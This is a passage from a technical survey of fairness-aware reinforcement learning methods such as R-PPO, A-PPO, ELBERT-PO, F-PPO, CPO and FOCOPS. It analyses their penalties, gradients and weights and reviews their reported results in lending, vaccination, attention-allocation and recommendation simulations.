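where $\Delta_t$ is the disparity over all steps so far, $\omega$ is the tolerance and $\zeta$ is the fixed weight. With a disparity of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and $\zeta=2$, every step loses 0.30 in reward, whatever the bank decides at that step.

The decision changes later penalties. PPO's critic predicts the total future reward, which now includes those penalties, so the advantage accounts for them. If a loan permanently raised the disparity by 0.001 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, it would add about $2\times0.001\times100=0.2$ in discounted penalties.

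Two features of this penalty make learning harder. First, the inputs to the bank's policy and critic include the applicant's score and group but not the running disparity. The same decision about the same kind of applicant can therefore earn very different rewards depending on earlier decisions, and the critic cannot predict the difference from its inputs. Second, the penalty counts early decisions too often, because each one affects the running disparity at every later step. The running disparity is least reliable at the start, when a group may have had only two or three good borrowers.

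Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) present ELBERT-PO, a later method that also uses a fixed weight, in *Equal Long-Term Benefit Rate*, an early version of *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*. They also use R-PPO as a baseline. Their text describes a penalty, but their formula adds the disparity to the reward, which would encourage unfairness, so anyone who copies it should check the sign.

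### A-PPO: two penalties in the advantage

Yu and colleagues proposed leaving the reward alone and changing the advantage instead. Their method is A-PPO, which they also call POCAR in their pseudocode. It replaces the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ with

$$\hat A^{\text{fair}}_t=\beta_0\hat A_t+\beta_1\min(0,\ \omega-\Delta_t)+\beta_2\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_t>\omega]\,\min(0,\ \Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1}).$$

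The threshold term, with weight $\beta_1$, is negative whenever the disparity is above its tolerance. The change term, with weight $\beta_2$, is negative if the disparity is above its tolerance and rises further at the next step. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all three weights are 1, the tolerance is 0.05, and a loan has an advantage of 0.10. If the disparity rises from 0.20 to 0.23, the result is

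$$0.10+(0.05-0.20)+(0.20-0.23)=0.10-0.15-0.03=-0.08.$$

A profitable loan now has a negative advantage, so PPO makes it less probable. If the loan had lowered the disparity to 0.17, the change term would be zero, but the advantage would still be negative, at −0.05. A-PPO penalizes increases in disparity and gives no credit for reductions.

The design comes from Lyapunov stability, a method in control theory for showing that a system settles at a desired state. An engineer looks for a quantity that is zero at that state and positive elsewhere, then shows that it falls at every step. Yu and colleagues use the disparity as this quantity. However, a penalty only encourages the disparity to fall, so the Lyapunov argument doesn't guarantee that A-PPO will bring it to zero.

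Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a weight in the reward, but A-PPO still requires the designer to set $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\omega$.

### Why the threshold term does not favor fairer actions

The threshold term depends on the disparity before the decision, so it is the same whether the bank approves or rejects the applicant. Call its value $c$. In an ordinary policy gradient, its expected contribution is

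$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]=c\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a penalty that is equal for every action does not change them on average. Suppose the bank approves an applicant with probability 0.7 and $c=-0.15$. The penalty lowers the log-odds of approval in proportion to $0.15\times0.3=0.045$ after an approval and raises them in proportion to $0.15\times0.7=0.105$ after a rejection. Approvals happen 70% of the time and rejections 30%, so the two effects average 0.0315 each and cancel, leaving only random noise.

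The result also holds when the disparity depends on past decisions, because those decisions are already fixed when the bank makes the current one. It holds with PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ too, as long as nothing is clipped, because the average of $\rho_t c$ over the old policy's actions is always $c$.

Clipping breaks the cancellation, but not in a way that promotes fairness. Suppose the bank approves half the time, and approval has an advantage of +0.10 while rejection has −0.10. With $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO raises the approval probability to 0.6, where the objective becomes flat. Adding the penalty $c=-0.15$ changes the advantages to −0.05 and −0.25. Their difference is unchanged, so PPO still raises the approval probability to 0.6 with the same strength. But the clipped objective now falls above 0.6, so PPO pulls the probability back to 0.6 if it goes higher. The penalty would have the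 same effect if approval were the fairer choice, so in this example it only limits how far the policy can change while disparity is high.

Many PPO implementations normalize the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the original advantages and the threshold term are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.10, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Normalizing the sum therefore makes the contribution of the original advantages 29% smaller than it would be without the threshold term.

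In lending and vaccination, Yu and colleagues rescale each of the three parts by its smallest and largest values before adding them. The threshold term is still equal for every action in a given situation, so it cancels. The rescaling matters much more for the change term, because a single decision hardly moves a group's true positive rate late in a run. Rescaling stretches these small changes to the same range as the advantage, and makes their effect depend on the most extreme value in the batch.

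The threshold term favors fairer actions if $\Delta_t$ includes the current decision. Suppose the bank has accepted 80 of 100 good borrowers from group 1 and 60 of 100 from group 2, and another good borrower from group 1 applies. Accepting this person makes group 1's rate 81/101, so the gap is 20.2 percentage points and the threshold term is −0.152. Rejecting them makes the rate 80/101, so the gap is 19.2 points and the term is −0.142. The difference of 0.01 favors rejection, which leaves the smaller gap. The remaining −0.142 is the same for both actions, so it still cancels. After 1,000 good borrowers per group, the difference would be only about 0.001.

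When $\Delta_t$ excludes the current decision, A-PPO's push towards fairness therefore comes almost entirely from the change term. This supports the criticism by Xu and colleagues that A-PPO accounts only for the disparity at the next step. A-PPO penalizes a loan that slightly widens the gap today, even if the loan would narrow the gap later by helping the borrower qualify for several more. Neither penalty passes through the critic, so A-PPO also cannot attribute a disparity that appears much later to earlier decisions, which R-PPO can do in principle.

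Xu and colleagues also object that A-PPO treats disparity as a property of the current state, although disparity depends on the whole history of decisions. This is easier to fix, since a designer could include each group's running totals in the state, but doing so would not make A-PPO look further ahead.

### ELBERT-PO: the gradient of a ratio of totals

ELBERT-PO penalizes the squared difference between the groups' ratios of totals. As before, $\eta^S_g$ is the expected discounted number of good borrowers accepted from group $g$, and $\eta^D_g$ is the expected discounted number who apply. With $q_g=\eta^S_g/\eta^D_g$, the objective for two groups is

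$$J(\pi)-\alpha\,(q_1-q_2)^2.$$

The ratio has no Bellman equation, but its numerator and denominator each have one. By the quotient rule,

$$\nabla q_g=\frac{\nabla\eta^S_g}{\eta^D_g}-\frac{\eta^S_g\,\nabla\eta^D_g}{(\eta^D_g)^2}=\frac{\nabla\eta^S_g-q_g\nabla\eta^D_g}{\eta^D_g}.$$

Both gradients on the right are ordinary policy gradients. The program can therefore estimate one advantage $A^S_g$ for accepted good borrowers and another, $A^D_g$, for all good borrowers, just as it does for the reward. The chain rule adds a factor of $2(q_1-q_2)$ from the square, which gives the fairness-aware advantage:

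$$A^{\text{fair}}=A-2\alpha(q_1-q_2)\left[\frac{A^S_1-q_1A^D_1}{\eta^D_1}-\frac{A^S_2-q_2A^D_2}{\eta^D_2}\right].$$

PPO then uses $A^{\text{fair}}$ in its clipped objective. The method needs one critic for the reward and two for each group, which makes five critics for two groups and eleven for the five sites in attention allocation. It estimates the totals by averaging over the episodes in each batch.

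Take a bank that accepts 80 of 100 good borrowers from group 1 and 60 of 100 from group 2. The gap is 0.20, so

$$A^{\text{fair}}=A-0.004\,\alpha\,\big[(A^S_1-0.8A^D_1)-(A^S_2-0.6A^D_2)\big].$$

The following table shows how a decision's advantage changes if it leads to one more person of each kind than the policy's average decision does.

| Expected result of the decision | In group 1 | In group 2 |
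|---|---|---|
| One more acceptance among existing good borrowers | −0.0040α | +0.0040α |
| One more good borrower, whom the bank accepts | −0.0008α | +0.0016α |
| One more good borrower, whom the bank rejects | +0.0032α | −0.0024α |

With $\alpha=50$, accepting one more existing good borrower from group 2 adds 0.2 to the advantage, and accepting one from group 1 subtracts 0.2. These values include effects on future applicants, which A-PPO does not account for.

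The last row shows a perverse incentive. Helping someone in the disadvantaged group become creditworthy counts against the bank if it later rejects that person, because the group's denominator grows. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a bonus $\nu\eta^D_2$ to the objective, which adds $\nu A^D_2$ to the advantage. In this example, the penalty disappears at $\nu=0.0024\alpha$.

ELBERT-PO is close to Lagrangian PPO. The expression $A^S_g-q_gA^D_g$ is the advantage for the linear constraint, with the group's current rate $q_g$ in place of the fixed target $c$. The factor $2\alpha(q_1-q_2)$ serves as the multiplier. It shrinks by 90% when the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.02, whereas a Lagrange multiplier could stay high enough to keep the gap at 0.02. Replacing this factor with the difference between two trained multipliers, $\lambda_+-\lambda_-$, would give a version of Lagrangian PPO for the ratio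 of totals.

With more than two groups, only those with the highest and lowest ratios would affect the gradient, and they might change from one update to the next. Xu and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation,

$$b_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big[\log\sum_g e^{\kappa q_g}+\log\sum_g e^{-\kappa q_g}\Big],$$

which is never below the true disparity and exceeds it by at most $2\log M/\kappa$ for $M$ groups. For five sites and $\kappa=20$, the excess is at most 0.16. In their harder attention task, $\kappa=1$ left a relatively large disparity. Values of 20 and 100 led to the same final disparity, but the reward was less stable at 100.

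### How researchers choose the weights

These weights have no natural scale, so researchers find them by trial and error. The appendices of the two papers list the values used. The three numbers for A-PPO are $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and a second value for R-PPO or ELBERT-PO is for the harder version of a task by Xu and colleagues.

| Simulation | R-PPO, ζ | A-PPO, Yu and colleagues | A-PPO, Xu and colleagues | ELBERT-PO, α |
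|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 200,000 |
| Vaccination | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10; 50 |
| Attention allocation | 10; 20 | 0.05, 0.32, 0.63 | 1, 0.15, 0.15 | 50; 20,000 |

The largest $\alpha$ is 20,000 times the smallest, partly because the size of the reward differs between tasks. In vaccination, the reward per step is a share between 0 and 1, while rewards in other tasks can be much larger. A weight that works in one simulation is therefore little help in choosing a weight for another.

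The two sets of A-PPO weights differ enough to affect the comparison between methods. In attention allocation, Yu and colleagues gave the change term 12.6 times the weight of the reward advantage, while Xu and colleagues gave it 0.15 times. Unless the later code rescales the terms, Xu and colleagues tested A-PPO with a fairness signal 84 times weaker. In lending the difference is only a factor of two, but Xu and colleagues also used a very strict tolerance of 0.005 there.

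To choose a weight for a target disparity, a designer has to train with several values and compare the results. Xu and colleagues did this for ELBERT-PO and found that raising the weight $\alpha$ usually lowered the disparity, with diminishing effect, but very large values could raise it again. They suspect that the bias term becomes unstable. Measurement noise is a likely cause, since with $\alpha=200{,}000$ an error of 0.01 in the measured gap changes the factor $2\alpha(q_1-q_2)$ by 4,000.

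A larger $\alpha$ also slowed learning in most tasks, because the reward became a smaller part of the training signal. The effect of $\alpha$ on the final reward depended on the task.

| Task | Effect of a larger α on reward |
|---|---|
| Lending | Higher |
| Vaccination, original and harder | Lower |
| Attention allocation, original | No clear effect |
| Attention allocation, harder | Slightly higher |

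Fairness therefore did not reduce return in every task.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Yu and colleagues compared A-PPO and R-PPO with unconstrained PPO, simple hand-designed rules, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within the constraint. They reported results in graphs, so the rankings are clearer than the sizes of the differences.

In lending, the most important comparison was between A-PPO and a rule that maximizes profit while equalizing true positive rates at every step. A-PPO earned more, even though it had to learn from experience and the rule was given both groups' score distributions and the exact probability of repayment at each score. The rule was fairer, although A-PPO's disparity was still competitive. CPO was among the fairest methods but failed to make a profit.

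All the fairness-constrained lenders except CPO also earned more than unconstrained PPO and a greedy profit-maximizing rule. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the number of loans, since the lenders that approved more applicants took more risks and made more money. But an unconstrained bank could copy a fair bank's policy, so its best possible profit cannot be lower. The result therefore shows that unconstrained PPO missed a more profitable policy, and that the fairness terms happened to push training towards one.

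In **attention allocation**, A-PPO and R-PPO performed about equally well in the original version with five sites. With ten sites and still only six units of attention, A-PPO was fairer than R-PPO and had a clearly higher reward. A greedy rule that sent attention wherever it expected an incident failed in the ten-site version, as incident rates rose out of control. CPO did poorly in the original version, but with ten sites it matched A-PPO's fairness and had a higher reward early in the episode. Training with PPO was two to three times faster than with CPO.

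In **vaccination**, A-PPO and R-PPO were equally fair and had similar rewards, with R-PPO slightly ahead. Both quickly brought the disparity close to zero, while under unconstrained PPO it grew steadily. CPO was again one of the fairest methods, but had the lowest reward.

Yu and colleagues attribute unconstrained PPO's lower score in the attention allocation task to their evaluation metric, which includes the fairness term. An unfair policy's disparity therefore lowers its reward score. They explain falling rewards in the vaccination task in a similar way. These two tasks can't show that fairness can be achieved without lowering return, or that it raises return. Only the lending task has a separate measure of return, the bank's cash.

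The 2022 results are good evidence for using reinforcement learning over hand-written rules, but weaker evidence for putting the penalty in the advantage. A-PPO clearly beat R-PPO only in the harder attention task. The gap was small in lending and absent in vaccination.

### ELBERT-PO against the earlier penalties

Xu and colleagues then compared ELBERT-PO with A-PPO, R-PPO and unconstrained PPO. In lending, ELBERT-PO reduced the disparity to 0.02, which was 87.5% below unconstrained PPO (about 0.16, calculated from that percentage) and more than 75% below both A-PPO and R-PPO. Its reward was still high.

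In the harder vaccination task, ELBERT-PO and R-PPO both reached a disparity of 0.01. ELBERT-PO matched the reward of unconstrained PPO, while R-PPO's reward was much lower. A-PPO left a relatively large disparity. In the harder attention task, ELBERT-PO had both the lowest disparity and the highest reward.

The methods differed much less on the original versions of these two tasks. In vaccination, all three fairness methods had almost the same low disparity, although ELBERT-PO had the highest reward. In attention allocation, even unconstrained PPO had a disparity of only about 0.05. The fairness penalty may therefore contribute little to a method's low disparity on the original attention task.

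Some of ELBERT-PO's lead over A-PPO may come from the weak weights Xu and colleagues gave A-PPO. The comparison with R-PPO is more convincing because they kept its original weight in lending and vaccination and doubled it in the harder attention task. ELBERT-PO also trains directly on the measure the experiments use to score fairness, while A-PPO and R-PPO rely on running disparities.

Xu and colleagues also tracked how the gaps closed, and it happened differently in each task.

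- In lending, the bank accepted many more good borrowers from the disadvantaged group, but the number of good borrowers in that group also fell slightly. Both groups' true positive rates rose.
- In vaccination, the disadvantaged community received more vaccines and the advantaged community fewer. Infections hardly changed.
- In attention allocation, incidents rose at the best-served site and fell at the worst-served one.

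The increase in incidents at the best-served site improves the ratio by making one group worse off. Overall reward was still the highest of any method, so improvements elsewhere outweighed this harm, but the people at that site might reasonably object. In lending, the slight fall in qualified applicants is what the perverse incentive would produce, although Xu and colleagues considered the fall too small to need correction. A-PPO and R-PPO showed a similar mild decline, so the ratio's denominator may not be the only cause.

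### F-PPO: separating fair decisions from a fair population

A bank can equalize true positive rates between two groups while their credit scores drift apart. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) therefore treats short-term and long-term fairness as separate problems. Short-term fairness concerns recent decisions, such as true positive rates over the last 300 steps. Long-term fairness means that the groups end up with the same distribution of scores. The paper's method, F-PPO, uses a different mechanism for each.

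F-PPO measures long-term fairness by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two groups' score distributions, which is the smallest average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. If a tenth of group 2 would have to move up by 2 points to match group 1, the distance is 0.2. When the distance is small, any decision rule that changes gradually with the score accepts the groups at similar rates. If a rule's approval probability changes by at most $\ell$ per point and the distance is $d$, the acceptance rates differ by at most $\ell d$, which is 10 percentage points for $\ell=0.2$ and $d=0.5$. A sharp cutoff has a much larger $\ell$, so the bound is weaker.

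Hu and colleagues prove a similar bound for equal opportunity, but it assumes the groups already have equal repayment rates. In lending, this is usually false until the gap in scores has closed.

F-PPO adds $\lambda R_t$ to the advantage, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight rather than a Lagrange multiplier. Let $\Delta^S_t$ be the short-term disparity, $\Delta^L_t$ the distance between score distributions, and $\delta$ a threshold. Then

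$$R_t=\begin{cases}\min(0,\ \Delta^L_t-\Delta^L_{t+1}) & \text{if }\Delta^S_t>\delta,\\ \max(0,\ \Delta^L_t-\Delta^L_{t+1}) & \text{if }\Delta^S_t\le\delta.\end{cases}$$

If recent decisions are fair and the score gap narrows from 0.50 to 0.48, the action gets a bonus of $0.02\lambda$. If recent decisions are unfair and the gap widens by 0.02, it gets a penalty of the same size. When the two goals conflict, the advantage doesn't change. Unlike A-PPO, F-PPO rewards improvement, but both account for only the next step.

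For short-term fairness, F-PPO changes actions before the bank carries them out, which Hu and colleagues call action massaging. The program samples a decision from the policy, then switches to another if that would reduce the short-term disparity and the policy gives the two decisions similar probabilities. If the probabilities can differ by at most 0.2, the program can reverse an approval when the policy gives approval a probability of 0.55 and rejection 0.45, but not when it gives approval 0.90.

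In lending, this limit is zero for the first iterations and then grows. With the published settings, it reaches about 0.5 after 63 iterations and 0.99 after 350, where the training curves end. By then the program can change nearly any decision, even one to which the policy gives a high probability, so the correction produces much of the short-term fairness. A real bank could not apply the rule directly, because the effect of an approval on a true positive rate depends on whether that applicant would repay.

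Also, training on massaged actions as if the policy had chosen them does not give the true policy gradient, because those actions no longer follow the policy's probabilities. If the program always turns approvals of a certain kind of applicant into rejections, for example, the policy never learns what an approval would have earned. Hu and colleagues train this way and argue that it needs no correction.

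Hu and colleagues tested F-PPO on the same three simulations. In lending, all methods earned similar rewards, and A-PPO, F-PPO and the equal-opportunity rule kept short-term disparity below 0.1. But the gap in the population's credit scores was smallest under F-PPO, where it kept shrinking, and largest under A-PPO, where it grew. This matches the earlier finding that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity and still widen that gap.

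In attention allocation and vaccination, F-PPO had the best long-term fairness and A-PPO the best short-term fairness. A-PPO had one of the lowest rewards in attention allocation and the lowest in vaccination, whereas Yu and colleagues had found it near the top in both. The tasks were not identical, and Hu and colleagues used different fairness measures, such as equal attention for all locations regardless of their incident rates. Still, the reversal means that how well A-PPO appears to perform depends heavily on who ran it and with which settings.

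Removing action massaging but keeping the long-term penalty on scores worsened short-term fairness in all three simulations, so the long-term penalty alone is not enough to make individual decisions fair.

### Qualification gain parity

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure how much people's qualifications improve under a policy. Qualification gain parity requires the expected total gain to be equal in both groups:

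$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t g(x_t,x_{t+1})\,\Big|\,G=1\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t g(x_t,x_{t+1})\,\Big|\,G=2\Big]=0,$$

where $x_t$ is a person's credit score and $g$ is the gain from moving between two scores. The gains add up step by step, so each group's total has a Bellman equation and a critic can predict it. This solves the one-step problem of A-PPO and F-PPO, because a loan gets credit for improvements that come much later.

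The choice of $g$ strongly affects the result. In the experiments, the gain is proportional to $x_{t+1}^3-x_t^3$, on the grounds that progress is harder at higher levels. On a scale from 1 to 7, moving from 6 to 7 counts $343-216=127$, while moving from 1 to 2 counts $8-1=7$, so the top step is worth about 18 times as much as the bottom one. A group that starts with low scores must therefore climb many more steps than the other group to reach parity, unless the bank holds the other group back.

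Equal gains also preserve any initial gap between the groups. Lear and Zhang offer a second version for designers who want equal final qualifications. It adds an imaginary earlier period in which both groups had the same scores, so the initial gap counts as part of the total gain.

Their method PPO-C subtracts $\beta_C\,C(\pi)^2$ from the objective with a fixed weight $\beta_C$. It uses a form of PPO that penalizes large policy changes instead of clipping them. A variant, PPO-Cb, adds a fixed penalty for violations of benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group. The penalty compares people from different groups and gives most weight to pairs with similar benefits. With its radius $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, a pair with equal benefits would count fully, and a pair whose benefits differ by 0.1 would count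 half.

They tested both methods in three lending simulations. Two used repayment probabilities fitted to data from Home Credit and Lending Club. In the third, both groups started with the same scores, but members of the disadvantaged group were more likely to lose points for reasons unrelated to the bank's decisions.

PPO-C and PPO-Cb had smaller disparities in qualification gain than ordinary PPO, A-PPO and a version of F-PPO without action massaging. This was expected, since only these two new methods trained on that measure. They also left smaller distances between the groups' score distributions in the two data-based simulations. This second result is more informative because F-PPO's long-term fairness term targets that distance directly.

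PPO-C's profits were fairly competitive with the baselines'. The extra term in PPO-Cb tended to lower profits, but PPO-Cb still made a respectable profit in the Lending Club simulation, where A-PPO had trouble making one. PPO-Cb had a smaller disparity in gains than PPO-C in the Home Credit simulation and a similar one elsewhere.

Lear and Zhang also split the disparity in gains into three causes: the immediate effect of decisions on scores, the delayed effect of moving people into different situations, and changes that would occur even if the bank rejected everyone. Training reduced the immediate effect more than the delayed one, so even with a critic that estimates future outcomes, the policy improved fairness mostly through the direct results of its loans.

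## Other constrained updates and value-based methods

Lagrangian PPO reacts to a violation only after it has happened, and a fixed penalty may never fully remove it. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit before each update. Other methods learn the long-term value of each action, and a few have proven bounds on unfairness during learning.

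### How CPO chooses a step

CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that stay close to the current policy and keep the predicted cost within its limit. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, write the update of a policy $\pi_k$ as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\big]\le\delta.$$

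The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$. Both advantages use states that the current policy has visited, so comparing candidate policies doesn't require running them.

Suppose a bank expects 4 units of profit for each unit increase in group 1's true positive rate and 3 for group 2's. Group 1's rate is 4 percentage points higher, and the constraint allows a gap of up to 5 points. For simplicity, suppose the trust region allows any two changes whose squares add up to at most 0.01, so neither rate can change by more than 10 points.

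| Step | Change in group 1's rate | Change in group 2's rate | New gap | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | +8.0 points | +6.0 points | 6.0 points | 0.500 |
| CPO | +7.6 points | +6.6 points | 5.0 points | 0.499 |

CPO moves the same distance as the unconstrained step but in a slightly different direction, so it stops at the tolerance and loses almost none of the expected profit. Lagrangian PPO with $\lambda=0$ would take the unconstrained step and start raising $\lambda$ only after measuring the violation. CPO also recomputes its multipliers for each update, so it doesn't accumulate past violations that could make it overshoot.

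Song and colleagues describe CPO as keeping to its constraints throughout training. This is only approximately true, because the new policy will visit different states from the old one. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extend CPO's error bound to the gap between two groups' returns. A step that looks fair can exceed the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

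where $\xi$ is the largest average advantage that the new policy has in any state, measured under the old one. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\xi=0.1$, this comes to 140, although a discounted sum of costs between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at ordinary settings, and CPO's safety in practice depends on small steps and good estimates. Estimates are a particular problem for small groups. With 20 good borrowers in the smaller group, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the gap was 11 points, far too large to place a limit at 5.

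If the current policy breaks the limit so badly that no policy in the trust region meets it, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the violation. A run of false alarms can therefore stop the bank from learning about profit. This may partly explain why CPO was fair but unprofitable in Yu and colleagues' lending tests, though they did not examine the cause.

CPO also requires a lot of computation. Solving for the step requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each pair of network weights. For a small network with 5,000 weights, the matrix has 25 million entries. CPO approximates the calculation, but it still needs second-order information that PPO doesn't use.

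A fairness gap can also be an unsuitable constraint for CPO. Chi and colleagues tried to use CPO to equalize returns between groups of users, but training did not converge. They suspect this is because CPO requires a cost that depends only on the state and action, whereas the gap between groups keeps changing with both groups' returns.

### FCPO and a denominator that stays fixed

In recommendation, the cost can take the form that CPO requires. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) develops fairness constrained policy optimization (FCPO) for a system that repeatedly shows users lists of $K$ items. The groups consist of items, not people. The reward is the number of items in the list that receive positive feedback, and the cost is the number of items in the list that belong to the sensitive group. FCPO trains one policy network and two critics, which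 predict future reward and future cost.

Since every list has the same length, the total number of items shown does not depend on the policy, so limiting a group's share is the same as limiting its count. If a system shows 20 lists of 10 items and one group may take up at most 60% of the items, that group is limited to 120 items and the other gets at least 80. The count is an ordinary cumulative cost, unlike the ratio of accepted to qualified loan applicants, whose denominator changes with the bank's decisions.

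The cost does not depend on how much users like the items, so this constraint resembles demographic parity. An equal-opportunity version would count only items that users would have liked, which would require knowing users' preferences for items the system never showed.

### FOCOPS: find the best policy, then fit the network to it

First-order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), which Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross introduced in 2020, avoids CPO's matrix by splitting the problem in two. It begins by ignoring the network and asking which action probabilities would be best in each state. The answer has a simple form,

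$$\pi^\star(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the constraint and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how far the probabilities may move. FOCOPS then trains the network to come as close as it can to $\pi^\star$, which takes only ordinary gradients. It skips any state in which the policy has already moved too far.

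In the earlier lending example, approving the profitable loan has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2. If the bank currently approves half of such applicants, rejection has advantages of −1 and −2. With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the target approval rate is 69%. With $\lambda=0.6$, it is 40%. The network may miss these targets because the same weights also determine its decisions about everyone else. Even if the target policy meets the cost limit, the fitted network can exceed it.

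In theory, FOCOPS finds the correct $\lambda$ and $\tau$ for every update by solving another optimization problem. That takes too long for large problems, so in practice engineers fix $\tau$ and update $\lambda$ by the same basic rule as in Lagrangian PPO, with an upper cap. The accumulating multiplier should therefore lag and overshoot in both methods, which differ mainly in how they update the policy.

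### Constraining one group at a time

Satija and colleagues adapted FOCOPS and Lagrangian PPO to limit the difference between groups' returns, which they call demographic parity. These returns can measure something other than the decision-maker's reward, such as the number of loans people receive. They give each group its own policy network and update one group's policy while holding the others fixed.

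This turns the gap into an ordinary constraint. If group 2 currently receives 60 loans and the tolerance is 10, group 1's update only has to keep that group between 50 and 70 loans. At least within a single update, this also removes the changing target that Chi and colleagues blamed for CPO's failure.

Song and colleagues concede that updating groups in turn may miss the best policy. Suppose group 1 receives 70 loans and group 2 receives 60. Each additional loan to group 1 would earn the bank 3, and each additional loan to group 2 would lose it 1, so one more loan to each group would earn 2 in total. But group 1 is already at its limit while group 2 stays at 60, and raising group 2 alone would lose money, so the updates leave both numbers unchanged.

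In one set of experiments, Satija and colleagues used three versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, as the groups: a standard one, one with feet twice as large, and one with ten times the friction. They ran ten random seeds per method. With a tolerance of 1,000 in return, ordinary PPO exceeded the limit, while both fair methods stayed within it throughout training. FOCOPS had only marginally higher returns than Lagrangian PPO, as expected if both use the same rule for $\lambda$.

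Ordinary PPO still did slightly better than the fair methods with a tolerance of 10,000, too large for any method to exceed. Its code included refinements that theirs lacked, so some of the apparent loss in performance from fairness in such comparisons comes from differences in implementation.

Another test used a maze with a small agent and one five times as large. The small agent could take a shortcut too narrow for the large one. All methods were unfair early on, because even random movement got the small agent to the goal sooner. The fair methods later brought the gap within the allowed limit, partly by delaying the small agent's learning until the large one reached the goal reliably. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint can work by holding back the better-off group. When they tested trained policies in new copies of both environments, neither fair method met the limit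 perfectly, though both were much fairer than PPO.

Both sets of experiments used a step size of 0.01 for $\lambda$, with very different effects. If the gap between robots is 1,000 above its tolerance, one update adds 10 to $\lambda$, while a gap in the maze that is 0.2 above its tolerance adds 0.002.

Song and colleagues extended the approach to policies that perform several tasks. They found that fairness in one task does not ensure it in another, even if the tasks are closely related. Their main experiments treated pairs of simulated robots as social groups and trained them to run forwards and backwards. The baseline was Satija and colleagues' method, whose single constraint alternated between the two tasks. The table gives the larger of the two tasks' gaps in return.

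| Pair of robots | Alternating constraint | Constraint on both tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid | 406 | 336 | 17% |
| Hopper and Humanoid | 469 | 238 | 49% |
| Hopper and HalfCheetah with high gravity | 856 | 589 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah, standard and with high gravity | 310 | 219 | 29% |
| HalfCheetah, standard and with large feet | 392 | 166 | 58% |
| Hopper and HalfCheetah with high friction | 805 | 488 | 39% |

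Song and colleagues report no significant loss of average return. Their results support constraining every task that matters, but differences between robot bodies are weak evidence about differences between groups of borrowers.

### Q-learning with groups that look alike

Value-based methods learn the action values $Q(s,a)$ and usually pick the action with the highest value, rather than adjusting action probabilities directly. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate these values from stored experience, so it can use each recorded decision in many updates.

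Chi and colleagues used deep Q-learning to equalize the returns of two groups. They proved that the gap in return is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\text{difference in rewards}+\text{difference in policies}+\text{difference in visited states}\Big).$$

If both groups have the same reward function and the same policy, only the last difference remains. The method is therefore meant to make the groups' visited states look alike. Each group has its own feature extractor, a network that converts a person's state into a list of numbers called features. A shared Q-network estimates values from these features. Training alternates between improving the value estimates and reducing the statistical distance between the two groups' features. Each round of alignment changes only the extractor of the group with the higher return, to limit harm to the other group.

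The proof concerns the states that people reach, while the algorithm aligns the network's representations of those states. Two groups can have similar representations and still differ in satisfaction, so whether the method works has to be tested experimentally.

Chi and colleagues tested the method on simulated users built from about a million film ratings and a similar number of book ratings. The system made 32 recommendations to each user and received the user's ratings as its reward. The experiments compared men with women, or younger users with older ones. In every setting, more frequent alignment reduced the gap in return between groups but also lowered the overall return. The paper's abstract says performance was maintained, but its results section reports a clear trade-off. Training was steadier when the distance between groups was measured by maximum mean discrepancy rather than the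 Wasserstein distance, with slightly higher returns but slightly larger gaps.

### Changing the problem so that ordinary PPO becomes fair

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also make the groups more alike, but they change the decision problem and leave the learning algorithm alone. They use a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave:

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),P(\cdot|s',a)\big)\Big).$$

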